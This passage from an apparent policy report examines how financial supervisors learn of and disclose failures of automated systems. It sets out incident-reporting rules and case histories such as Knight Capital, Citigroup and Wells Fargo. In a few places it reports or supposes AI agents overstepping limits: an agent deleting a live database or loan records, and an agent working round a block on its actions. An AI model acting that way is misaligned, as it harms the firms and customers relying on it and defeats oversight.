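Examiners have more difficulty when a bank hasn't kept a record. Procedures that the OCC (2026) published on 27 August require them to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. They can now issue a "matter requiring attention", their main formal criticism, only for an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law or for a departure from prudent practice. The departure must be one that has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or puts the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. For anything less, an examiner can offer a "supervisory observation" but can't require a plan in response or track whether the bank acts.

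Suppose an examiner finds in November that the $500 billion bank keeps no usable log of what its loan-servicing agent does. The agent hasn't lost any money, and no rule about agents requires the log. Unless the gap breaks some other record-keeping law, the examiner can probably only make an observation. In December the agent deletes the records. The examiner may now have grounds for a formal criticism, but the evidence of what the agent did is missing.

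This also weakens the argument from general duties, which depends on the agencies' power to act against unsafe or unsound practices. The OCC and the FDIC defined that phrase in a joint rule, which the August procedures implement. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, so its examiners may have more discretion.

The OCC made the change so that examiners and banks would concentrate on what could do serious financial damage. That priority is sensible for a supervisor whose main job is keeping banks solvent but poor for early warning, because the first signs of trouble with an agent are likely to be small errors and gaps in the paperwork. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap the higher bar for criticism, arguing that it could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

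### Britain and Singapore

British supervisors kept closer to the 2011 approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its principles in statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA expects these banks to keep an inventory of their models, tier them by risk and have them validated independently. Its definition of a model allows qualitative output, so a language model can qualify, and the 2023 text does not exclude generative or agentic AI. The problem with periodic validation remains, but the bank has to list the system in its inventory.

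British firms must also tell their regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. If a bank found that its agent had been misdirecting payments, it could hardly justify not reporting this. But the duty relies heavily on the firm's judgement, and the firm may not yet see a run of small errors as one problem.

In November 2025, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. The guidelines explicitly cover generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. These are only proposed guidelines, so the contrast with the American exclusion is smaller than it looks. Singapore's older, binding rules on technology risk are stricter. They require a bank to tell MAS within an hour of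 discovering a severe malfunction or security incident, and to send an analysis of the root cause within 14 days. That analysis is similar to the explanation Railway gave the public after the PocketOS incident, but only MAS reads it.

### Who has to be told

Guidance on models mostly affects what a firm knows about its own systems, while other laws set when it must tell anyone else. The broadest in finance is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer incidents at nearly every kind of financial firm. American banks have a narrower duty under the 36-hour rule. Regulation SCI, from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covers exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading systems. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the plan in June 2025, so the firms most likely to let an AI agent place orders remain mostly outside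 the regulation.

Trading has a second set of rules, which regulators wrote after automated systems had disrupted markets. American brokers send details of every order in listed shares and options to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. European firms report their trades to national authorities. The American market access rule also requires brokers to check orders against pre-set limits before they reach an exchange. The EU's rules on algorithmic trading require similar checks and a way to cancel all of a system's orders at once.

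Newer laws cover AI itself. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most powerful models.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU, since January 2025) | Major computer incident, judged by clients affected, downtime, cost and similar criteria | 4 hours after the firm classes it as major, and 24 hours after noticing it; later reports give the cause | National financial authority | Only anonymous yearly totals |
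| 36-hour rule (US, since 2022) | Computer incident that materially disrupts a bank's business, or probably will | 36 hours after the bank decides it qualifies | The bank's federal supervisor | None |
| Regulation SCI (US, since 2015) | Outage, intrusion or rule breach in a covered system | At once, then in writing within 24 hours; minor events quarterly or in the firm's own records | SEC | None, though affected members usually get a notice |
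| Consolidated Audit Trail (US) | Every order | Next trading day | SEC and self-regulators such as FINRA | None |
| Transaction reports (EU) | Every trade in a covered instrument | Next working day | National authority | None |
| Market access rule (US) | No incident report; the broker must block orders over its limits | Yearly review and certification | Stays with the broker, open to examiners | None |
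| Algorithmic trading rules (EU) | No incident report; the firm must test and monitor its algorithms | Yearly self-assessment | Stays with the firm, open to the authority | None |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure failures | National market surveillance authority | None |
| SB 53 (California, since January 2026) | Critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | State emergency services office | Anonymous yearly summary, from 2027 |
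| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Safety incident at a large developer | 72 hours | State office for AI oversight | Yearly report by the office |

The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73, but that date has been in doubt. The article depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

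Banks will have little to report under the Act. In finance, the high-risk category covers mainly the credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, so an agent that makes payments or edits databases falls outside it. The Act also reduces reporting for providers that already have equivalent duties under other EU laws, and this probably applies to banks under DORA. These providers need to report only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as ethnic discrimination by a credit model.

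The two American state laws have even less to do with a bank's daily work. SB 53 covers developers and catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York put its new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, but AI developers will file the reports. None of these laws would have required PocketOS to report its lost database, so its sector still counts as lightly governed.

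### No box for an agent

Apart from those required by the AI laws, almost every incident report in the table is triggered by an outage, a breach or a broken rule, and nobody has to ask whether an agent caused it. Under the 36-hour rule, the bank would have to report the deletion of the loan-servicing records if it stopped customers from making payments or the bank from running its business. The rule prescribes no form, so the bank could comply by phoning to say that loan servicing is down. The supervisor would learn of the failure within about two days, but might not learn for months that an agent caused it.

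DORA has proper forms, but they have a similar gap. In the final report, a firm classifies the root cause under headings such as malicious action, process failure, system failure, human error or an external event. If an agent used valid permissions to do the wrong thing, one bank could plausibly classify the mistake as a process failure, another as a system failure and a third, if an engineer had granted those permissions, as human error. An authority that wanted to count agent failures would have to read the free-text explanations and rely on firms having mentioned the agent.

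Less disruptive failures may not trigger a reporting deadline. Suppose an AI agent gives 300 borrowers the wrong figure for paying off their loans early. The bank's computers are all running, nobody has broken into them, and the bank corrects the figures when customers complain. This is an autonomous failure, but probably not a reportable incident under either regime.

Trading records come closest to solving this, because firms make them for every order, whether or not anything goes wrong. In EU transaction reports, a firm must state who made the investment decision and who executed it. If an algorithm did either, the firm enters a code that identifies the algorithm. An authority could use that code to find every trade that a particular trading agent decided on, although it couldn't tell from the code alone whether the agent was a language model or a twenty-year-old formula. No comparable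 record exists for what a bank's agents do to its databases or customers' files.

Pre-trade limits also produce useful records. When a broker's system blocks an agent's order for being a hundred times too large, it creates a time-stamped record of a near miss. A large broker probably has many of these records, but the market access rule doesn't require it to report the count to anyone, so the errors that the controls catch are the least visible.

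### Who may read the file

After a bank reports a failure to its supervisor, most of the resulting record is confidential. OCC and Federal Reserve regulations make an examination report the agency's property, and a bank generally can't publish it without permission, even to defend itself. The US Freedom of Information Act separately exempts records of bank examinations. European and British supervisors have their own secrecy rules. By contrast, anyone can download the database of American crash reports for driverless cars.

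There are decent reasons for the secrecy. A bank that expected its admissions to be published would admit less, and a half-understood report about missing loan records could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. Confidentiality may therefore give the supervisor better information while leaving the public with less. Analysts who want to know how often agents fail lose the most, because they need only the number of failures and their causes, which would reveal little about any one bank's finances.

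A bank can discuss its own mistakes even though its examinations are secret. The secrecy rules protect the supervisor's work, and the bank's original business records are generally its own. A bank could publish an account of how its agent came to delete the loan-servicing records, much as Railway's engineer did for PocketOS. It has no duty to do so, beyond any listed company's duty under securities law to tell investors about material events, and its lawyers would probably advise against it.

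The main exception to secrecy is formal enforcement. American banking agencies have to publish most of their final orders, and an order can describe in some detail what a bank did wrong. Under the August procedures, though, the OCC will generally give a bank the chance to fix a problem through confidential supervision before it takes formal action. A bank that fixes its agent promptly may therefore never appear in a public order. Public orders will tend to cover cases where the bank failed to fix the problem or did serious damage, and they will appear long after the agent's first mistake.

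## Case histories of automated trading failures

Stock exchanges publish prices all day, so when a trading program goes badly wrong, investors can see the effect without waiting for a report or a public enforcement order, which comes late. In four well-documented cases from the United States, China and Europe, prices jumped or collapsed within minutes. Explaining what happened took two weeks in one case and two years in another, and people still argue about the most famous case.

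### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered much of the loss. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned.

The investor used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how fast it sold. This rule was weak because heavy trading doesn't always mean there are plenty of buyers. Suppose 50,000 contracts change hands in a minute, so the program tries to sell 4,500 in the next. If the firms that buy those 4,500 trade them among themselves three more times, they add 13,500 to the volume and 1,215 to the program's next target, even though no new buyer has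 appeared.

This seems to be roughly what happened. Economists who studied account-level records found that 16 high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, handled almost a third of that day's E-mini volume. Yet their combined net holdings rarely exceeded 3,000 contracts, so they were not going to absorb 75,000.

As prices fell, many other traders withdrew. The futures exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. Trading in individual shares had no such pause, and some orders were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a penny at which dealers never expect to trade.

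The SEC (2010) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, announced a review the same day. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their preliminary findings to 18 May and their final report to 30 September. The preliminary report ran to 151 pages and drew on data for over 19 billion traded shares, but Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) found its six working hypotheses "not very illuminating". It did contain one strong lead, a firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported. The final report described that firm's program as the trigger, and Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, identified the firm as the asset manager Waddell & Reed.

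CME Group disputed this, arguing that the futures market had stayed orderly because at the worst moment its prices swung only about a fifth as widely as those of a fund tracking the same index. CME had an obvious interest in defending its market, but Euromoney's *Securities trading* also reported doubts among traders. An analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* was quite sure that "there was no market manipulation."

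In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel to create a false impression of demand or supply. He pleaded guilty, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. BBC's *Trader made error in 'flash crash', Citigroup says* describes his spoofing as contributing to the instability behind the 2010 flash crash. Some economists who reconstructed the order book concluded that his orders were very unlikely to have caused it. His conviction doesn't settle the question, because spoofing is a crime whether or not a crash follows. The most likely cause is still a careless selling program in a thin market, with Sarao at most adding to the imbalance.

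The exchange had records of Sarao's orders from the first day, but the official 2010 report did not mention him. Investigators can have a complete audit trail and still be unsure which of its millions of entries matter.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled roughly a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's order against the firm, traces the failure to an update of its order router. The router takes a "parent" order from a customer and sends smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it has filled the parent.

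The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. For the 2012 update, Knight's programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting in each order) that had formerly switched Power Peg on. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

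On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated a function that no longer stopped when it should have. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Knight had a warning from 8:01 a.m., about 90 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a very large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function on those servers too.

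Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reported that the losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy.

Other traders could see the damage as it happened. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight acknowledged a technology problem that day and put the loss at about $440 million the next day. The SEC published its account of the servers, the flag and the emails on 16 October 2013, more than 14 months later.

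### Everbright Securities, 16 August 2013

A year after Knight's failure, the Chinese broker Everbright Securities had a similar one. A program trading the firm's own money sent the Shanghai exchange 23.4 billion yuan of unintended buy orders. It bought 7.27 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) of shares. China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013) reported that the main Shanghai index rose 5.96% within three minutes.

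The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) found that Everbright's trading program made faulty calls to its own functions and that the check on how much it could spend failed, according to WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. *Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013) reported that Everbright had begun designing the system only in June and had used it for fewer than 15 trading days. The department that ran it had never been part of the firm's internal risk controls. Staff stopped the trading by pulling power plugs, according to the headline of Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013).

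For about three hours, until Everbright announced its error at about 2:20 p.m., the public knew that prices had jumped but not why. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* lists the rumours, which included good economic news, a fault at the exchange and a "fat finger", or a trader's typing mistake. The last guess was fairly close, but Everbright's board secretary denied it, and the regulator later fined him for misleading investors, according to Shine, a Shanghai news site.

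Everbright had meanwhile begun to hedge, selling 1.85 billion yuan of shares through exchange-traded funds that day. The CSRC treated the hedging as trading on inside information, because the firm knew of the error a few hours before the public did. The regulator confiscated 87 million yuan of unlawful income and fined the firm 520 million, Shine reported. Everbright first estimated its loss from the error itself at about 194 million yuan.

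The CSRC explained the error unusually quickly. Caixin's *Closer Look* (2013) dates the regulator's first account to 18 August, two days after the error, and the regulator gave details of testing and risk controls on 30 August.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup's failure began with a typing error by a trader in London, who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares on a British bank holiday. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader entered 58 million in the box for index units instead of the one for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system built a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

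The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the system used a default price of −1 and displayed minus 58 million, which looked right to someone expecting 58 million.

Several controls then worked, each on part of the basket:

| Stage | What happened | Value still able to trade |
|---|---|---|
| Order entry | The system created 349 orders | $444 billion |
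| Limits the trader couldn't override | They cancelled 58 orders | $196 billion |
| Entry to the trading system | It rejected 7 orders | $189 billion |
| Checks during trading | They suspended 242 orders | $24.6 billion |
| After about 14 minutes | The trader cancelled the rest | None, but Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion |

Citigroup sold only about 0.3% of the mistaken basket, but that was 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. The bank lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Stockholm's main index fell 8% at one point, according to the BBC.

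The trader had received 711 warnings in a single pop-up, which showed 18 lines at a time. One click dismissed every warning that the system allowed traders to override. The list included a warning about the basket's total value, but it gave no figure because the system lacked the market data to calculate one. A second box then gave the total as roughly $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The bank's monitoring also failed. The team that usually watched such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass on any of the 284 alerts about very large orders. Its staff were calling other trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. A separate monitoring team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

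Citigroup admitted that evening that one of its traders had made an error. It also said it was briefing regulators and exchanges (Bloomberg News, *Citi Says European Authorities Are Scrutinizing 2022 Flash Crash*, 2024). The detailed explanation did not come until 22 May 2024, when the FCA and the PRA issued fines totalling £61.6 million, according to the law firm Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch*. Germany's regulator added a fine of about €13 million (BaFin, *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024).

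The bank and its supervisor had known about the weakness for much longer. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that Citigroup's internal auditors found in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode warnings in this order system. The auditors warned that erroneous orders could disrupt the market. Ten days later the PRA wrote to the firms it regulates about automatic blocks on large trades, and in November it told Citigroup that its pre-trade checks were insufficient. These warnings came about a year and a half or more before the crash, and they are the best evidence in these cases that regulation can reveal a problem early. But only the bank and its supervisor saw them, and the bank didn't fix the problem in time.

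### Prices gave the alarm, and records gave the cause

The table gives the five dates for each case, in local time.

| Date | Flash Crash | Knight | Everbright | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure began | 6 May 2010, 2:32 p.m. | 1 August 2012, 8:01 a.m. (first emails); unwanted trades from 9:30 | 16 August 2013, soon after 11 a.m. | 2 May 2022, 8:56 a.m. |
| Firm found it | Unclear, since no single firm failed | Soon after 9:30 a.m. | Before the afternoon announcement | 9:07 a.m. |
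| Supervisor heard | Same day | Almost certainly the same day | Same day | Same day |
| Public heard | Within minutes, from prices | Prices within minutes, firm's name the same day | Prices within minutes, firm's name about three hours later | Prices within minutes, bank's name that evening |
| Cause explained in public | 30 September 2010, still disputed | 16 October 2013 | 18 August in outline, 30 August in more detail | 22 May 2024 |
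| Wait for the explanation | Almost 5 months | Over 14 months | 2 weeks | Over 2 years |

In all four cases, people noticed the failure from public market prices, without a supervisor first having to find it in an audit trail. But prices didn't show whose program had failed. At Citigroup, even the staff responsible for watching its orders didn't connect the falling market with their own bank.

In the Flash Crash, no firm admitted a mistake, so the agencies had to identify the seller from trading data, which took 12 days. The other three firms identified themselves within hours, but investigators still needed internal records, such as the time of an email or the number of lines in a pop-up, to work out why the controls had failed.

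The time an authority took to explain a failure seems to depend on its reason for writing. The American agencies wrote their 2010 report to explain a crash and finished it in under five months. The Knight and Citigroup accounts came in negotiated settlements, which took far longer but contain the detail another firm would need to check its own systems. The CSRC was by far the fastest, but its explanation, "program call errors", wouldn't help another broker much.

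These dates show how a delay in publishing findings can keep useful details from other firms. Everbright's program malfunctioned two months before the SEC published its findings on Knight. The outline of Knight's disaster was already well known, and any broker could have learned from it that a trading system needs a hard limit on its total orders. But the unread emails and the account limit that couldn't stop an order were not yet public.

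The prediction that finance leads is about half right for fast failures in public markets. The public learned of these failures within a day, but it is much less clear that finance explained the faults before similar ones appeared elsewhere. Software firms had surely botched updates long before Knight did, but few had to publish an account. The public also learned of the failures quickly more because prices were public than because firms had any duty to report incidents. A mistake of the same size in a private loan book would not have moved an index, and errors in investment models can go unnoticed for years.

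### Safeguards that came afterwards

After the Flash Crash, regulators began trials of circuit breakers for individual shares in June 2010 and of clearer rules for cancelling mistaken trades in September. That November, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which it had proposed before the crash. In 2012 it ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail because investigators had struggled to assemble records from many separate markets.

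Knight's case gives less support to the view that rules prevent such failures, because the market access rule already applied to the firm. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the certificate the rule required, but certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC attributed to a drafting error that nobody noticed. Knight's reviewers had listed existing controls without asking what would happen if the router itself failed. The SEC (2013) described the $12 million settlement as its first enforcement action under the rule. Regulation SCI followed in 2014.

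*IT glitch causes dark days at Everbright*, in The Irish Times, cited a report that the China Securities Regulatory Commission was planning to improve its supervision after an error at Everbright that the regulator called "unprecedented". Everbright could have prevented the failure without new rules by testing its system adequately before putting it into use.

On 13 May 2022, Citigroup added a block in London that would cancel any basket worth more than $4 billion. Its New York desk had had a similar block since May 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. The bank also cut its limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million, and lowered the price move that would suspend trading in a share from 15% to 5%. Staff had loosened that threshold in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. Citigroup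 made all these changes in 11 days.

### Fixed programs and agents

None of these programs was an agent in the sense used here. Power Peg repeated an instruction because the code that should have stopped it was in another part of the program; it didn't pursue a goal or choose among tools. Citigroup's case isn't an autonomous failure by the definition given earlier, since a person approved the basket twice. The seller in the Flash Crash chose its program and set the 9% target. Only Knight and Everbright come close to autonomous failure, because their software took harmful actions that nobody had approved.

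The objection is right about the mechanism inside the program, but much of what went wrong was outside it, and speed is the clearest example. Knight's staff were at their desks trying to help, but the firm lost $460 million before they could stop the orders. An agent with access to payments could do damage just as quickly, and its owners would also need a way to disconnect it even if they didn't yet understand the fault.

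Like automated trading systems, AI agents can be given far more power than their jobs require. Knight's router could trade billions of dollars through an account whose $2 million limit was not enforced, and the PocketOS agent could delete a live database with a stray key.

People will probably ignore warnings about agents much as they ignored the 97 emails and the 711 lines. Anthropic's finding that users approve nearly all of its coding agent's permission requests supports this. Agents might help, because software can read 97 emails without getting bored, but someone would have to give it the authority to act on them.

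Other features of these cases don't transfer well to AI agents. A fixed program usually does the same thing when engineers rerun it with the same inputs, so they can test an explanation of the failure. An agent may take different steps when rerun, so investigators could need longer than they did for Knight, even with better logs.

An agent can also respond to a block by looking for a way round it. The PRA describes Citigroup staff doing this in May 2018. An exchange rejected an order to buy 3.5 million shares because it exceeded the limit for a single order, so a trading desk split it in two and resubmitted it. The purchase was supposed to match a sale of the same size, but the exchange had rejected the sale as well, and the desk didn't notice in time. The first piece alone pushed up the closing price and cost the bank $2.7 million. An agent told to complete the order might well do the same,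 though Power Peg could not have devised such a workaround.

Price movements quickly exposed the failures in these four cases. Most agents don't trade in public markets, so if one wrongly changes customers' records or sends them the wrong letters, there is no such signal.

### Failures too small to move prices

These cases are famous because they moved prices, so they are weak evidence of how often trading software fails. Enforcement documents give a glimpse of the smaller failures that are missing. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and sent out automatic price quotes based on it. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC described the episode two years later only because of the much larger failure that followed.

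The PRA's notice describes three more incidents at Citigroup. The first was the split order of 2018. In November 2020, a software change applied the wrong price limits to some of the bank's own trades and caused a minor loss. The third incident, in May 2021, was potentially far worse. One client's order generated new orders at about 600 a second, reaching 1,066,493 before staff stopped it. A software bug had switched off the control that should have caught duplicates, so the bank's monitoring teams received no alert, and the exchange noticed the problem before the bank did.

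That incident most closely resembles a runaway agent, and it shows that order records can expose a failure even without a crash. An exchange that monitors message flow can catch a fault before prices react. But the PRA's public account came three years later, in a notice about a different mistake. If the London desk had had New York's block in 2022, the $444 billion basket would have been recorded only in an internal log, and the other three incidents might still be confidential.

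Better controls will therefore tend to remove cases from the public record, including near misses that other firms could learn from. Nobody can estimate a failure rate from the incidents that remain. The two firms' documents describe four smaller failures and two large ones, but the regulators selected these failures to support a case against each firm, and no such document exists for brokers that never had a large failure.

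## Case histories of credit, rating and investment models

Most financial models estimate whether a borrower will repay, how safe a bond is or how much risk a portfolio carries, and do not send orders to an exchange. A wrong estimate usually does not move any public price that day. In the six financial cases below, the public learned of the fault between ten weeks and more than eight years after it began.

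### Mortgage ratings before 2008

During the American housing boom, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into bonds and sold the bonds in slices. Owners of the top slice lost nothing until defaults had wiped out the slices below it. Rating agencies, which grade the risk of bonds, used models to decide how much of this protection the top slice needed to earn their best grade, triple-A.

The models treated a large nationwide fall in house prices as very unlikely. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that the rating agency Moody's simulated 1,250 economic scenarios for each pool of mortgages. Moody's never gave the scenarios with falling prices more weight as house prices climbed to record levels.

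The agencies also underestimated correlation, the tendency of loans to default together. In a hypothetical example, a bond holds 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top slice loses money only if more than 20 default. If the loans default independently, the chance of a loss is about one in 48 million. Now suppose house prices have a one-in-ten chance of falling, and each loan's chance of default is 32% if they fall and 2% if they don't. The average is still 5%, but the top slice loses money about one time in ten. Until prices fall, a modeller sees about 2% of loans default and may think a model that assumes 5% is too cautious.

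Rising house prices hid the problem for years, because a borrower who couldn't keep up could sell the house or refinance, and the loan then appeared in the data as repaid in full. Many subprime loans (those to borrowers with weak credit) also had low payments for the first two years. House prices peaked in 2006. Early in 2007 a year-old index of subprime bonds fell sharply, and on 10 July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 such bonds. Official explanations followed between 2008 and 2011.

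This failure could last without anyone hiding anything, because the assumptions looked fine as long as prices rose. There may also have been deception. In 2015 Standard & Poor's, another rating agency, paid $1.375 billion to settle federal and state claims that it had misled investors about its ratings.

### Moody's and the bug in its model

Moody's had a much smaller failure in the same period, an ordinary programming mistake. A constant-proportion debt obligation (CPDO) was a new kind of bond whose issuer sold insurance against defaults by large companies. It promised investors two percentage points more than the rate at which banks lent to one another. The SEC (2010) found that Moody's built a model for these bonds and gave the first of them its top rating in September 2006.

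In January 2007 an American investment bank's model produced different results from Moody's model. A Moody's analyst in New York investigated and found a coding error in the Moody's model. The error had raised the model's output by 1.5 to 3.5 notches (steps on the rating scale) for bonds from eleven issuers, worth just under $1 billion.

Moody's fixed the code on 12 February but did not change the ratings. One member of the rating committee had written in January that they wanted to avoid "a hint that the model has a bug". On 27 April the committee voted against downgrades, partly to protect the company's reputation. Moody's began downgrading in January 2008, citing market conditions without mentioning the error.

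The Financial Times exposed the bug on 20 May 2008, using internal documents. Six weeks later Moody's acknowledged that some committee members had considered inappropriate factors, and it later dismissed three managers. The SEC brought no fraud case, because the committee had met in Europe and the SEC wasn't sure American law applied.

Moody's took about four months to find the error, and another 16 months passed before the public learned of it. Better testing could have helped Moody's find the error sooner, but it could not have shortened the delay in disclosure.

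### AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg, a Californian investment manager, used a computer model to make most of its investment decisions. One component measured risks that many shares have in common, such as those of belonging to the same industry. Another, the optimizer, balanced those risks against expected returns. In April 2007 two programmers connected a new risk component to the optimizer, but some of the figures arrived as decimals and others as percentages, and the code did not convert them. A risk of 5% sent as 0.05 would look like 0.05%, a hundredth of its real size. The optimizer therefore gave the shared risks little weight.

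According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), an employee found the error in June 2009 while working on a replacement for the risk component. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and not to fix it until the replacement was ready. Clients were already complaining about poor returns and too much exposure to certain industries, which the firm blamed on market volatility. Other staff corrected the code that autumn, and in November an employee who felt compelled to report the error told the chief executive.

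SEC examiners began an examination of AXA Rosenberg on 31 March 2010. The firm told them about the coding error at the end of that day and told its clients on 15 April. The error had affected more than 600 portfolios and cost clients about $217 million. Financial Planning's *AXA Rosenberg to Pay $242 Million Over 'Coding Error'* reported that the firm agreed to cover those losses and pay a $25 million penalty. Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, accepted a $2.5 million penalty and a ban from the industry, without admitting or denying the findings.

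The timing suggests that the examination prompted the firm to tell its clients. It may have been planning to tell them anyway, but its chairman had known for nine months and its chief executive for more than four. The SEC (2012) later credited a former senior executive with substantial help in the investigation, so the public explanation also depended on an insider's cooperation.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage tool

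After the housing crash, many Americans who had fallen behind on their mortgages asked for a modification, meaning easier terms that might let them keep their homes. Wells Fargo used software to decide who qualified. The software overstated the lawyers' fees for a foreclosure, so it sometimes marked qualified borrowers as ineligible.

Wells Fargo's estimate of the damage grew with each review. The initial figures come from Fortune's *Wells Fargo May Have Accidentally Foreclosed 400 Homes* (2018) and the revised ones from Fortune (2018). Gibbs Law Group's *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate* quotes the bank's dates for the original error and the related errors it found later. The last row comes from the findings in the *Consent Order* (2022) of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces consumer law at large banks.

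| Account | Period of the error | Borrowers wrongly refused | Homes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's quarterly report, 3 August 2018 | April 2010 to October 2015 | About 625 | About 400 |
| Bank's revised filing, 6 November 2018 | March 2010 to April 2018 | About 870 | About 545 |
| CFPB order, 20 December 2022 | At least 2011 to April 2018 | About 3,200 accounts with wrong outcomes | Some, number not given |

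The last row may cover a wider set of mistakes, so the number of refusals did not necessarily quadruple. The CFPB found that Wells Fargo noticed the problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it had not stopped anyone from getting a modification. The bank tried to correct the formula, and in March 2018 it discovered that the correction had not worked. The common summary of the case, that the bank corrected an error in 2015 and disclosed it in 2018, is therefore too kind to the bank.

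Wells Fargo's handling of the software error looks more like a bad investigation than a cover-up. The plaintiffs in *Ryder et al v. Wells Fargo* (2021) alleged that the bank kept using the faulty software after discovering the error in 2013 and told neither regulators nor the public until August 2018. However, the CFPB did not find that the bank deliberately concealed this error.

Regulators were paying attention to the business. In 2011 the OCC ordered Wells Fargo and other large banks to repair their foreclosure practices, and it kept that order in force until May 2016. The tool was refusing qualified borrowers throughout those five years and for almost two years afterward.

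In its *Order re Motion for Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved $18.5 million for 510 class members, on top of $15 million the bank had already paid them. These borrowers had known for years that the bank had refused them, but none of them could see that it had refused hundreds of others for the same bad reason.

### Equifax's credit scores

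Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay. On 17 March 2022 it changed the code on a scoring server. The CFPB (2025) found that some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one. Scores depend on details such as the age of a person's oldest account, so a wrong date can change a score even if the credit file is correct. In its summary of the case, the CFPB traced the fault to "test code" that Equifax had put into a live system.

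The error lasted about three weeks. Equifax (2022) says it fixed the problem on 6 April, while the CFPB says the error ended on 8 April. The trade publication National Mortgage Professional broke the story on 27 May, citing an anonymous source in the credit-report resale business. Inman (2022), a property news site, reported the source's estimate that about 12% of scores were affected. Most of those changed by ten points or less, and fewer than 1% of all scores changed by more than 20.

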